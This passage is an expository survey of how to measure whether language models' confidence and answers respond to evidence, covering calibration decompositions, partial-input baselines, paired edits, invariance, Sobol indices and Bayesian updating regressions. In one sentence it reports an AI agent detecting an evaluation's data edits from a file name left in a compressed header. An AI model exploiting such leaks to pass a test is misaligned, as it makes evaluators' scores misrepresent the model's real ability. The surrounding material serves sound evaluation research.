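The error between problems is the squared difference between a problem's average confidence and its average success, averaged over problems. For the error within problems, take any two states s and t of a problem and define

δ = (c_t − c_s) − (p_t − p_s)

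For two states of the same problem, δ is the change in confidence minus the change in the chance of success. The error within a problem is half the average of δ² over all ordered pairs of its states. Both averages over problems give more weight to problems with more states.

The proof takes three steps. First, the average squared error in a problem is the square of its average error plus the variance of its errors, as for any set of numbers. Second, the variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two of them. Third, the difference between the errors in states t and s is (c_t − p_t) − (c_s − p_s), which rearranges to δ.

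A case from Li and colleagues shows how large the second part can be. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has a swollen abdomen. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The model is Qwen3.5-9B, before any training for this task, and its success rate is the share of ten sampled answers that were correct.

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence |
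|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% |
| History and physical examination | 40% | 99% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |

Between the first state and the fourth, success rises by 80 points and confidence by 4, so δ is −0.76. Average confidence is 39 points above the average success rate of 60%, which makes the first part of the error 0.151. The second part is 0.104. For a model that reported 60% in every state, the first part would be zero and the second would be 0.112, the variance of the success rates. The real model's small rises in confidence therefore reduced the second part by only 0.008.

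Calibration doesn't control the second part, because it only constrains averages over states with the same confidence. A model that gives every state of a problem that problem's average success rate is calibrated. Since its confidence never changes within a problem, δ is the change in success with the sign reversed, and the second part equals the variance of success within the problem. Choosing a different constant confidence for the problem can't lower it. Calibration doesn't eliminate the first part either, since a model that reported the overall success rate for every problem would be calibrated and still have errors of both kinds.

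The second part also counts overreaction, though, so it doesn't measure insensitivity alone. If the two test results in the patient example are the evidence states and p is the chance of illness, the second part includes all of the constant model's error of 0.035. But it also includes 0.024 of the overstating model's error of 0.029, because that model's report rises by 89 points between a negative and a positive result, while the chance of illness rises by only 49. A large second part means that confidence moves by the wrong amount, and one has to look at the changes themselves to see whether it moves too little or too much.

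### Confidence that ignores the answer

A confidence score can also ignore the answer it is supposed to rate. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They gave each question a random success rate between 0 and 1, then made each of its answers right with that probability. They scored four artificial estimators (methods that assign confidence to answers).

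| What the estimator reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's success rate | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 0 at random, at the question's success rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

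The second estimator assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question, yet it does well on ECE and has an AUROC of 0.83. Its AUROC is high because most pairs of answers come from different questions, and right answers tend to come from easier ones. AUROC therefore reveals the flaw in the constant model from the patient example, but not in an estimator whose confidence depends only on the question's difficulty.

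Stability and sensitivity are two of the three measures that Xia and colleagues propose. To compute them, they sample ten answers to the same prompt and group them by meaning. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence within the largest group, averaged over questions. Sensitivity is the average difference in confidence between answers in the largest group and answers in the smallest, minus the average difference among answers within the largest. If every answer in the largest group gets 80% and every answer in the smallest gets 50%, the sensitivity for that question is 0.3. The third measure, robustness, is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across ten wordings of the instruction that produce equivalent answers.

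None of the three measures requires knowing which answers are right, which makes them easy to compute. Sensitivity therefore doesn't show whether an estimator gives higher confidence to right answers or to wrong ones. An estimator that gave 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one would be as sensitive as a perfect one. A sensitivity well below 1 may also be appropriate. If the common answer has a 60% chance of being right and the rare one 10%, the ideal difference in confidence is 0.5.

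Xia and colleagues tested ten real estimators on 11 models, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. The models came from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families, which are now old. Five estimators used the model's output, such as its token probabilities or stated confidence, four used its internal activations, and one was a separate classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right. On the two datasets reported in most detail, every estimator scored at least 0.89 for robustness and stability, but none scored above 0.25 for sensitivity. Stated confidence scored 0.03 for sensitivity on one dataset and 0.07 on the other.

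The clearest case is an estimator called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It probes the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model has written an answer, so its sensitivity was 0.00. Yet on the two datasets its ECEs were 0.06 and 0.08 and its AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.82, and it ranked best overall when Xia and colleagues combined all the measures. A similar probe at the end of the answer had sensitivities of 0.21 and 0.10. Xia and colleagues suggest that estimators are more sensitive when they use information from the answer as the model writes it.

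To check whether the new measures duplicate the old ones, the researchers compared how each measure ranks the estimators and models, using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. ECE and the Brier score had a τ of 0.64. Sensitivity was closest to AUROC, with a τ of only 0.26. The new measures also produced very different rankings from one another, with τ ranging from −0.80 to 0.50, and none was meaningfully related to accuracy. Scores on the new measures improved slightly with model size, though not consistently across estimators. The tests covered only short factual questions in English, and GPT-4o judged which answers had the same meaning, so its mistakes could affect the results.

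These findings support the point that confidence can be well calibrated without reflecting all the relevant information. However, Xia and colleagues' sensitivity measures whether confidence changes with the answer being evaluated, not with the evidence in the prompt. An estimator could assign very different confidence to two diagnoses, yet leave both values unchanged whether or not the prompt includes the biopsy. Conversely, Li and colleagues measure confidence before the model answers, so their score would have zero sensitivity by this measure even if it followed the evidence perfectly.

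### Calibration for every input

One could object that the constant model counts as calibrated only because the usual definition groups together all patients given the same probability. Among patients with a positive test, it still gives a 10% chance of illness, though half are ill. If calibration had to hold separately for every possible input, the constant model would fail, as would any model whose confidence stayed the same when the evidence changed the probability. On this view, insensitivity is a kind of miscalibration that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect.

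The objection is mathematically correct. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* distinguishes the risk among people with the same characteristics from the risk among people with the same prediction. These differ when a model gives the same prediction to people with different risks. Calibration in the usual sense concerns only the risk among people with the same prediction. *Predictions as statements and decisions* defines a stricter property that conditions on both the input and the forecast, and describes constant 50% forecasts as "well calibrated but rather poor" when the input would support better ones.

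The 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues ranks the possible demands in four levels:

- Mean calibration requires the average prediction to match the overall frequency.
- Weak calibration requires a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.
- Moderate calibration requires 10% of the patients rated at 10% to be ill, and likewise for every other figure.
- Strong calibration requires the prediction to be right for every combination of patient characteristics.

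According to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, each level implies the ones below it. The paper uses "calibration" for the moderate level, as does most work on language models. The constant model is moderately but not strongly calibrated, so the two failures are distinct under moderate calibration but not under strong calibration.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study what separates the two levels. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Half of them could have a true risk of 100% and the other half 20%. The classifier would still be calibrated, though its figure would be wrong for everyone. Grouping loss measures this error. With the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probability among cases that get the same confidence, and

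Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Irreducible loss is the loss that remains when every prediction is as good as the input allows. If the test result is the only useful information in the patients' files, the irreducible loss is 0.055. In that case, the constant model has no calibration error and a grouping loss of 0.035, while the overstating model has a calibration error of 0.029 and no grouping loss. A model with no calibration error and no grouping loss must report the true probability for every input, so it cannot ignore evidence that changes that probability.

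Grouping loss is hard to measure because the true probabilities are unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take cases with the same confidence, divide them into groups by their features, and compare how often the outcome occurs in each group. If the cases with 70% confidence split into two equal groups with frequencies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that confidence is at least 0.01. It could be larger, since the true probability may also vary within each group. The researchers found grouping loss in pretrained image and text classifiers, especially when the test data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) was the first paper to study it in models that generate text.

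Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration "utopic". Twenty yes-or-no findings already give more than a million combinations, most of which will never occur in a dataset, and long prompts are almost all unique. One patient's outcome shows very little about whether 50% was the right figure. A model's chance of answering correctly is a partial exception, because researchers can sample many answers to the same input, as Li and colleagues do. With ten samples, though, an estimate of a 50% success rate is typically off by about 16 percentage points.

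Multicalibration is a compromise between the moderate and strong levels. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Their example is a lender that assigns everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that figure is the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated there but harm the members who would repay. Protecting every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, so multicalibration requires calibration only within each of a specified collection of large groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that an algorithm can learn such predictions from labelled examples, and that adjusting an existing model in this way need not make it less accurate.

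Whether multicalibration detects a model that ignores evidence depends on how the groups are defined. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of grouping prompts by topic, so that a user can trust the scores on average across medical questions. The constant model would pass if all the patients fell under one topic, but it would fail if patients with positive and negative results were in separate groups. So under multicalibration, ignoring evidence also counts as miscalibration, but only when someone has used that evidence to define the groups.

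Even strong calibration covers only the inputs that actually occur. Suppose every patient's file also contains a doctor's note that agrees with the test. A model that used the note and ignored the test would report the right probability for every file, so it would be strongly calibrated. But if someone reversed the test result and left the note alone, the model's reported probability would not change.

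## How can a tester find out whether a model uses its input?

A tester has to change the input and run the model again, because the model's behaviour on the original input cannot show whether it used that input. Zhang and Li (2026) prove this for AI agents that analyse data in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* For any run in which an agent reaches an answer from some evidence, one can construct a second agent that takes the same steps and gives the same answer on that evidence, but responds differently if the evidence is edited. A grader who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score. For example, when the doctor's note always agrees with the test, a model that reads only the note gives the same probabilities as one that reads the test.

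### Removing part of the input

The simplest test is to remove the evidence and measure how much the model's accuracy drops. Early examples come from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) trained a version of its model that ignored the pictures, and it got 17.2% of the answers right, compared with 19.4% for the best version that used them. In *VQA* (2015), which introduced a much larger dataset, a question-only model scored 50.4% and the best model with pictures scored 57.8%. People guessing without the picture scored 40.8%. The question-only model probably did better than they did because it had learned which answers were common in the dataset.

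Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed how strong these patterns were in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the picture and rarely asked about things that weren't in it.

The same problem turned up in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On six of them, it did significantly better than always giving the most common label. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, it scored 69.0%, compared with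 34.3% for the most common label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) labelled 67% of SNLI examples correctly with a simple text classifier that read only the hypothesis. They traced this result to how the hypotheses were written. Paid workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong models that read both the caption and the hypothesis. The best model scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

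They concluded that the models relied heavily on these giveaways. They may be right, but the experiment does not prove it, because examples without giveaway words could also be harder for a model that reads both sentences properly. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out that a hypothesis-only model is a different model from the one under test. Its success shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model with the full input uses it.

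A failed baseline also doesn't show that a dataset has no shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added a code word to each premise and each hypothesis. When the premise contained A, for example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so a model given only one sentence could do no better than chance, but a model given both could get every answer right without understanding either. Feng and colleagues also found a similar shortcut in the real SNLI data. Giving a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, though the noun looked useless to a human reader.

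### Removing input from the model under test

A tester can avoid the problem of the different model by withholding the input from the model under test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, questions from six image and video benchmarks without supplying the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy.

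That ratio gives credit for lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies:

retention = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without, on questions with four options. The raw ratio is 0.75, but with c at 25% the corrected figure is 20/35, or 0.57. For one small model, two benchmarks had almost the same raw ratio, 0.83 and 0.85, but their corrected figures were 0.27 and 0.66. Repeating the test also helps to identify guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only 4 all three times.

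How a tester removes the input can affect the result. *HumanVQA* (2026) sent only the text to models that accept text alone, and a plain grey image to those that require a picture. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they said nothing and it answered as if it had seen one. More generally, Elazar and colleagues warn that a model rarely sees half an input in training, so a changed answer could be a reaction to the strange format rather than to the loss of evidence.

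A model can score high without the evidence by using patterns in the dataset or general knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates the two by training a model on part of a benchmark's text, without images, and testing it on the rest. On a benchmark that builds its questions from templates, this training raised a model's score without images by 17.9 points. It helped little on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level knowledge, although GPT-4o, an older model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images.

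However, even a model that uses its evidence perfectly can lose no accuracy when a tester removes that evidence. In the patient example, a model without the test result should call everyone healthy, and it would be right about 900 of the 1,000 patients. With the test result, it would still be right about 900: 810 of the 820 patients with negative results and half of the 180 with positive ones. Its accuracy stays the same, though the probability of illness it assigns to each patient moves from 10% to either 50% or 1.2%. Removal therefore shows whether a model needs the evidence to score well, but not whether it uses the evidence when it has it.

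### Paired edits

A stronger test is to replace the evidence and compare the model's two answers. Goyal and colleagues built a dataset for this by asking workers to choose, for each question and picture, a similar picture for which the same question had a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong. Accuracy fell from 48.2% on the original data to 41.4% on the new pairs for a question-only model, and from 60.4% to 54.2% for the best model given pictures. For 22% of the questions, workers couldn't find a suitable second picture among the 24 offered, for instance because hardly any photo shows a banana that isn't yellow.

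*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) kept the individual examples unchanged but changed how often each answer occurred. For example, if most plates in the training pictures are white, most plates in the test pictures are some other colour, so a model that has learned to answer "white" loses accuracy. This test shows a habit across the whole dataset, while paired pictures can show it for a single question.

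*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) extends the idea of pairs to larger groups. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to an original example, each with its own correct answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. This standard is demanding, since a model that was right 80% of the time, independently on each input, would be consistent on only 41% of sets with four members (0.8⁴). But a model that ignored the differences between members would never be consistent on a set whose members had different correct answers.

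CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrows from software testing and covers both kinds of edit. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test checks a basic ability on simple examples.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the answer.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should change the answer in a known way.

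For a model that judges whether a review is positive, replacing "Mexican food" with "Indian food" is an invariance test, and replacing "tasty" with "bland" is a directional test. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Writing edits by hand is slow, so Elazar and colleagues automated them for language inference and similar tasks. They kept each hypothesis but replaced its premise with one from a random other example. If the hypothesis is "The other men were shuffled around" and the new premise is "The dog barked", the right answer becomes "neutral". They counted how often the model's answer changed, leaving out cases where it was already "neutral". Manual checks showed that the answer should have changed in 92% to 100% of the swaps, depending on the dataset. The models did not always rely on the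 shortcuts in their data. When GPT-3 got more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but its answers changed less often after a swap, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

Random swaps show only that the premise matters in some way. To find out which cue a model follows, a tester has to change one cue at a time. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It moves one cue within the record of the work and leaves the actual error in place, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue.

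### Comparing edits with plain reruns

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edit caused it. The tester also has to run the unedited input twice to see how often the answer changes without an edit. Suppose a tester gives two models the same 100 patient files and asks for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The irrelevant edit changes the patient's name, and the relevant edit reverses the correct diagnosis. The counts in this example are invented.

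| Second run | Steady model: changed | Steady model: unchanged | Erratic model: changed | Erratic model: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | 6 | 94 | 40 | 60 |
| Irrelevant edit | 8 | 92 | 41 | 59 |
| Relevant edit | 30 | 70 | 45 | 55 |

The relevant edits affect the steady model more, even though it changes its answer after only 30% of them and the erratic model after 45%. The erratic model also changes 40% of its answers when nothing in the file has changed, so the relevant edits add only 5 points, compared with 24 for the steady model. This instability probably also explains the erratic model's apparent failure on the invariance test, where its 41% is almost the same as its rate for plain reruns. The patient's name probably has no effect on either model, and both miss most of the relevant edits.

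Zhang and Li made this comparison for agents that answer biology questions from data on individual cells. Their irrelevant edits shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers. The agents' answers agreed 98% of the time both after such an edit and in plain reruns, so the edits had no visible effect.

Zhang and Li split relevant edits into two kinds. A withdrawal removes the support for any answer, for example by deleting the gene that the question is about. A flip makes the data support a different answer, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell. Withdrawal is the weaker test, because an agent that keeps its answer may have reached it by ruling out the other options with the remaining data. After a flip, only one answer fits the data. In their main score, a correct answer counts only if the agent also switches to the new answer after the flip and, after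 the withdrawal, either changes its answer or reports that the data do not support one. This requirement lowered the score of agents built on Claude models from 95% to 41%. Under a stricter version, which accepts only such a report after a withdrawal, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

A tester who makes edits of this kind needs to check that the edited data supports the intended answer. Zhang and Li did this by choosing a statistic for each question in advance and recomputing it on every edited file. They also removed traces of the editing after one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header.

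### Counterfactual invariance

Sometimes a tester cannot make the edit. For example, no simple procedure can rewrite a product review as its author would have written it in a worse mood. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define invariance for such cases and derive a sign of it that testers can look for in ordinary, unedited data.

Let X be the text, Y the label to predict and Z a feature that should not affect the prediction. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

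f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with exceptions only in cases that have zero probability. Nobody ever observes both X(z) and X(z′) for the same review. But an invariant model can depend only on the part of the text that Z does not influence, and this restricts how its predictions can be related to Z across many reviews. The restriction depends on what causes what:

| How the data arise | Example | What invariance implies |
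|---|---|---|
| The label influences the text | Predict a film's star rating from a review; genre should not matter | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The text influences the label, and an outside cause affects both Y and Z | Predict how many readers find a review helpful; its sentiment should not matter | f(X) is independent of Z |
| The text influences the label, and whether a case enters the data depends on both Y and Z | The same task, on a dataset that over-represents helpful positive reviews | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

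In the first case, suppose fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. Even an invariant model will then predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average, because the ratings really are higher. But among reviews with the same rating, its predictions should not vary with genre.

In the second case, suppose that book reviewers are more cheerful than other reviewers, and that book buyers are readier to mark reviews as helpful. The част of the text that sentiment does not influence, such as the quality of the argument, is then unrelated to sentiment, and so are an invariant model's predictions. Comparing only reviews with equal numbers of helpful votes would create a false link between argument quality and sentiment, because a badly argued review with many votes is more likely to be about a book, and so more likely to be cheerful.

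In the third case, the selection creates a link between sentiment and the quality of the argument, and comparing reviews with the same label removes that link. This result also requires that there is no outside common cause and that the link between Y and Z is purely spurious, meaning that once one knows Z and the part of the text that Z does not influence, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y.

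Veitch and colleagues tested this by training models with a penalty for breaking one of the two independence conditions. In one experiment, they altered the form of the words "the" and "a" in reviews to add a useless signal associated with the rating. Here the label influences the text, so the right condition is independence given the label Y. With that penalty, reversing the signal changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty. On unaltered reviews where the label was the product category, a model trained with the wrong penalty was more sensitive to sentiment than one trained with no penalty.

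A model can meet the right independence condition without being invariant. Suppose it predicts 30% for half the reviews of each sentiment and 70% for the other half, and changing the sentiment of any review switches its prediction from one figure to the other. The distribution of predictions is the same for both sentiments, yet every prediction depends on sentiment. Independence in the data is therefore weaker evidence of invariance than the result of an actual edit, and is most useful when nobody can make the edit.

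### Sobol indices

An edit test changes one thing at a time and can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs and asks how much of the variation in the output comes from each. Its usual measures take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, they are

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

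The first-order index measures how much the average output changes with Xᵢ when the other inputs vary freely. The total index measures how much the output still varies when all the other inputs are fixed, so it includes the interactions between Xᵢ and those inputs.

Suppose a model reads a test result and a note on whether the blood sample was fresh or spoiled. A spoiled sample makes the test worthless, so the model reports these chances of illness:

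| Sample | Positive test | Negative test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Spoiled | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 70% | 30% | 50% |

If all four combinations are equally common, the variance of the output is (0.4² + 0.4² + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.08. Each column average is 20 percentage points from the mean, so the variance of the column averages is 0.04 and the first-order index of the test result is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5. The row averages are both 50%, so the first-order index of the sample note is zero. A tester who looked only at first-order indices would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the note.

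The total indices correct this. The note moves the output between 90% and 50% when the test is positive, and between 10% and 50% when it is negative. The variance is 0.04 in both cases, so the note's total index is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5. The test result has a total index of 1, because the output changes only when the test result can count. Feng and colleagues' code words are a more extreme case. If a model reads the label from the pair of words, neither word alone predicts the output, but changing either one can change it.

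This method requires the tester to vary the inputs independently. Suppose a model uses only the doctor's note, and the note agrees with the test result in every file. The test result would then predict the model's output perfectly, and an index calculated from those files would give the test result a score of 1. Files where the two disagree would show that its true score is 0, but the tester has to create them, and a model may behave oddly on files that would never occur in practice.

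### Gradients

Testers can use less computation by calculating the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. Words can't change by a tiny amount, so for language models researchers take the slope with respect to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. One calculation gives a slope for every word in the prompt.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes around the current input. Suppose a model's belief p depends on its evidence through the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the log odds. The gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a belief of 50% but only 0.001 at 99.9%. Evidence that had raised the belief from 50% to 99.9% would therefore have almost no gradient, although removing it would return the belief to 50%. A large gradient can also mislead if the output is steep at one point and flat on either side. Feng and colleagues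 note more generally that explanations which replace a complex model with a simpler local approximation can never be completely faithful to it. Gradients can help a tester choose which words to edit, but the effect of the edit is better evidence of whether the model uses those words.

### Measures for language models

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in a model's probabilities. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, measure these with the targeted persuasion score. The tester chooses a target answer and compares the model's distribution over answers with and without some added text:

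score = W(distribution without the text, target) − W(distribution with the text, target)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest weighted amount of probability that must move between answers to turn one distribution into another. The tester sets the weight of each move. In the basic version, all wrong answers are equally wrong, and the score is the rise in the target's probability. Suppose a model gives "Tagalog" a 1% chance of being the official language of Austria, and a false news report raises this to 40%. The score is 0.39, even if "German" is still the model's most likely answer. A score of 1 means the text moved all the probability from other answers to the target, and −1 means the reverse.

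Other versions of the score consider how close the answers are. Suppose a model rates movies from 0 to 9, and a favourable review moves it from a 1 to a 4, each given with 100% confidence, when the target is 5. The basic score is zero, because the model never gives a 5. If distance is the difference in ratings divided by 9, the score is the distance to the target before the review minus the distance after it, or 4/9 − 1/9 = 0.33.

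An earlier persuasion score used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It detects small shifts but not their direction. A text that moves a model from 50% to 90% on an answer gets the same value as one that moves it from 50% to 10%, whereas the basic targeted score is 0.4 for the first and −0.4 for the second. Nguyen and colleagues also found that contradictory information had more influence at the start or end of a text than in the middle, but this pattern did not appear in the models' most likely answers.

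A high persuasion score is not always good, since a model that believes every false news report would get one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a measure that subtracts the response to irrelevant cues. Models estimated a quantity after seeing a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. The prompt attributed the number either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. For each kind of source, the anchoring index is

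ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

An index of 0 means that the number had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the numbers did. Source selectivity is the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random one. Suppose the true value is 100, so the two numbers are 150 and about 67. If a model estimates 120 and 80 after seeing the random numbers, its index for the random source is about 0.5. If it copies the numbers from the reliable source, its index for that source is 1, and its selectivity is about 0.5.

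Jhang found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, nearly copied random numbers when it gave a single estimate, with an index of about 0.95. Even a perfect index for a reliable source would leave such a model with almost no selectivity. Low selectivity can also be a good sign, because a model that can already give the true value has reason to ignore both sources. This limits the measure in practice. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already give too many of the true values, so Jhang dropped the planned formal tests of anchoring for them.

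### Excessive invariance

A model is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that should alter it. Insensitivity to input is a failure of this kind, and training a model to be robust can cause it. Robust models give stable answers when someone misspells a word or rephrases a question, and a developer might try to achieve this by training a model to ignore all small edits. But "the patient has a fever" and "the patient has no fever" differ by one word, so a model whose answer never changes when a single word does must be wrong about one of the two patients. The same is true of any two inputs that have different correct answers but differ only by edits the model ignores.

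Specifying which feature the model should ignore is safer, but it can also remove useful information. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment cannot use the extra detail that enthusiasm produces, even if that detail predicts helpfulness in every setting. Some giveaway words in language inference are also legitimate evidence. Gururangan and colleagues note that "animal" is common in implied hypotheses partly because a dog is an animal, so a model that learned to disregard the word would lose a valid inference.

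The loss can be worth accepting if the feature's relation to the label is likely to change. In Veitch and colleagues' tests on product reviews, reversing the association between sentiment and the label sharply reduced the accuracy of models without a penalty, in one case to below chance. Models with the right penalty did somewhat worse on data like their training data, but much better than the others after the reversal. Too strong a penalty, however, makes the model useless. On a language inference dataset, the most heavily penalized model gave every input the same label, so it was perfectly invariant, like the constant model in the patient example. An invariance score therefore means little without a responsiveness score from the same model.

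### Whether the answer moved by the right amount

A model can pass both kinds of edit test and still change its belief by the wrong amount. In the patient example, the correct probability of illness rises from 10% to 50% after a positive test, but the overstating model reports 90%. A model that updates too little might report 12% after a positive test and 9% after a negative one. Both models, like a correct one, move in the right direction and ignore the patient's name. The test result also has a first-order Sobol index of 1 for all three, because the index measures an input's share of the output's variance, not how large that variance is.

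The persuasion score measures the size of the shift but not how large it should be. With "ill" as the target and a positive test as the added text, the overstating model scores 0.80, the correct model 0.40 and the sluggish model 0.02, so ranking by this score would put the overstating model first. To tell which model is right, a tester needs to know the strength of the evidence, which in this example is a likelihood ratio of 9.

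## How far should a belief move, and which failure does a wrong number reveal?

Once a tester knows the prior and the likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule gives the probability a model should report. In the patient example, a positive test should raise the probability of illness from 10% to 50%. If a model reports 29%, the tester can't tell from that number alone why it is too low. The model may have given the test too little weight, or it may have arrived at 50% and reported a lower number. To tell these apart, the tester has to vary the prior and the evidence across many cases and measure how closely the reports follow each.

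### Grether's regression

The standard method comes from the economist David Grether, who wanted to know whether people ignore base rates, as psychologists had claimed. Inexperienced or unpaid subjects did, as Grether reported in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model* (1980, online edition 2017). The method gives each term of Bayes' rule its own exponent. In the form used by *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024),

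stated odds = (prior odds)^β × (likelihood ratio)^α

Taking logarithms turns this into an equation that a tester can fit by linear regression:

ln(stated odds) = β × ln(prior odds) + α × ln(likelihood ratio)

A model that follows Bayes' rule and reports its belief accurately has both coefficients at 1. An α below 1 means the reports move too little in response to the evidence, and an α above 1 means they move too much. A β below 1 means the prior counts for too little, which is called base-rate neglect, and a β above 1 means it counts for too much.

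Suppose the regression gives 0.8 for the prior and 0.4 for the evidence. After a positive test, the stated odds are (1/9)^0.8 × 9^0.4, or about 0.42, which is equivalent to the 29% probability above. The obvious explanation is that the model underweights the evidence. Now suppose both coefficients are 0.5. The stated log-odds are then exactly half the correct ones, as if the model had worked out the right answer and then moved its report towards 50%. It would report 75% instead of 90%, and 25% instead of 10%.

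| Test result | Correct | Coefficients 0.8 and 0.4 | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| Negative | 1.2% | 7% | 10% |

The compressed report is exactly right after a positive test, because the log-odds of 50% are zero and half of zero is zero. A tester who looked only at patients with positive results would therefore find no error.

A user could undo the compression by doubling the log-odds of every report. No such rule works for the model with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4, because it can give the same report for patients whose correct probabilities differ. It reports 85% for a patient with a prior of 90% and no test, where the correct figure is 90%, and also for a patient with a prior of 50% and two independent positive tests, where the correct figure is 98.8%.

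The coefficients can also be wrong in opposite directions. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of how stories affect people's beliefs, subjects' reports contracted towards 50%, yet subjects over-reacted to informative signals. Neither "conservative" nor "over-reactive" alone describes both errors.

Some models also lean towards one answer whatever the evidence, which an intercept in the regression can pick up. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) separates such a lean from a weak response to evidence in models that judge investments. It varies the evidence from four unfavourable items to four favourable ones and fits the curve

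score = tanh(k(x − δ))

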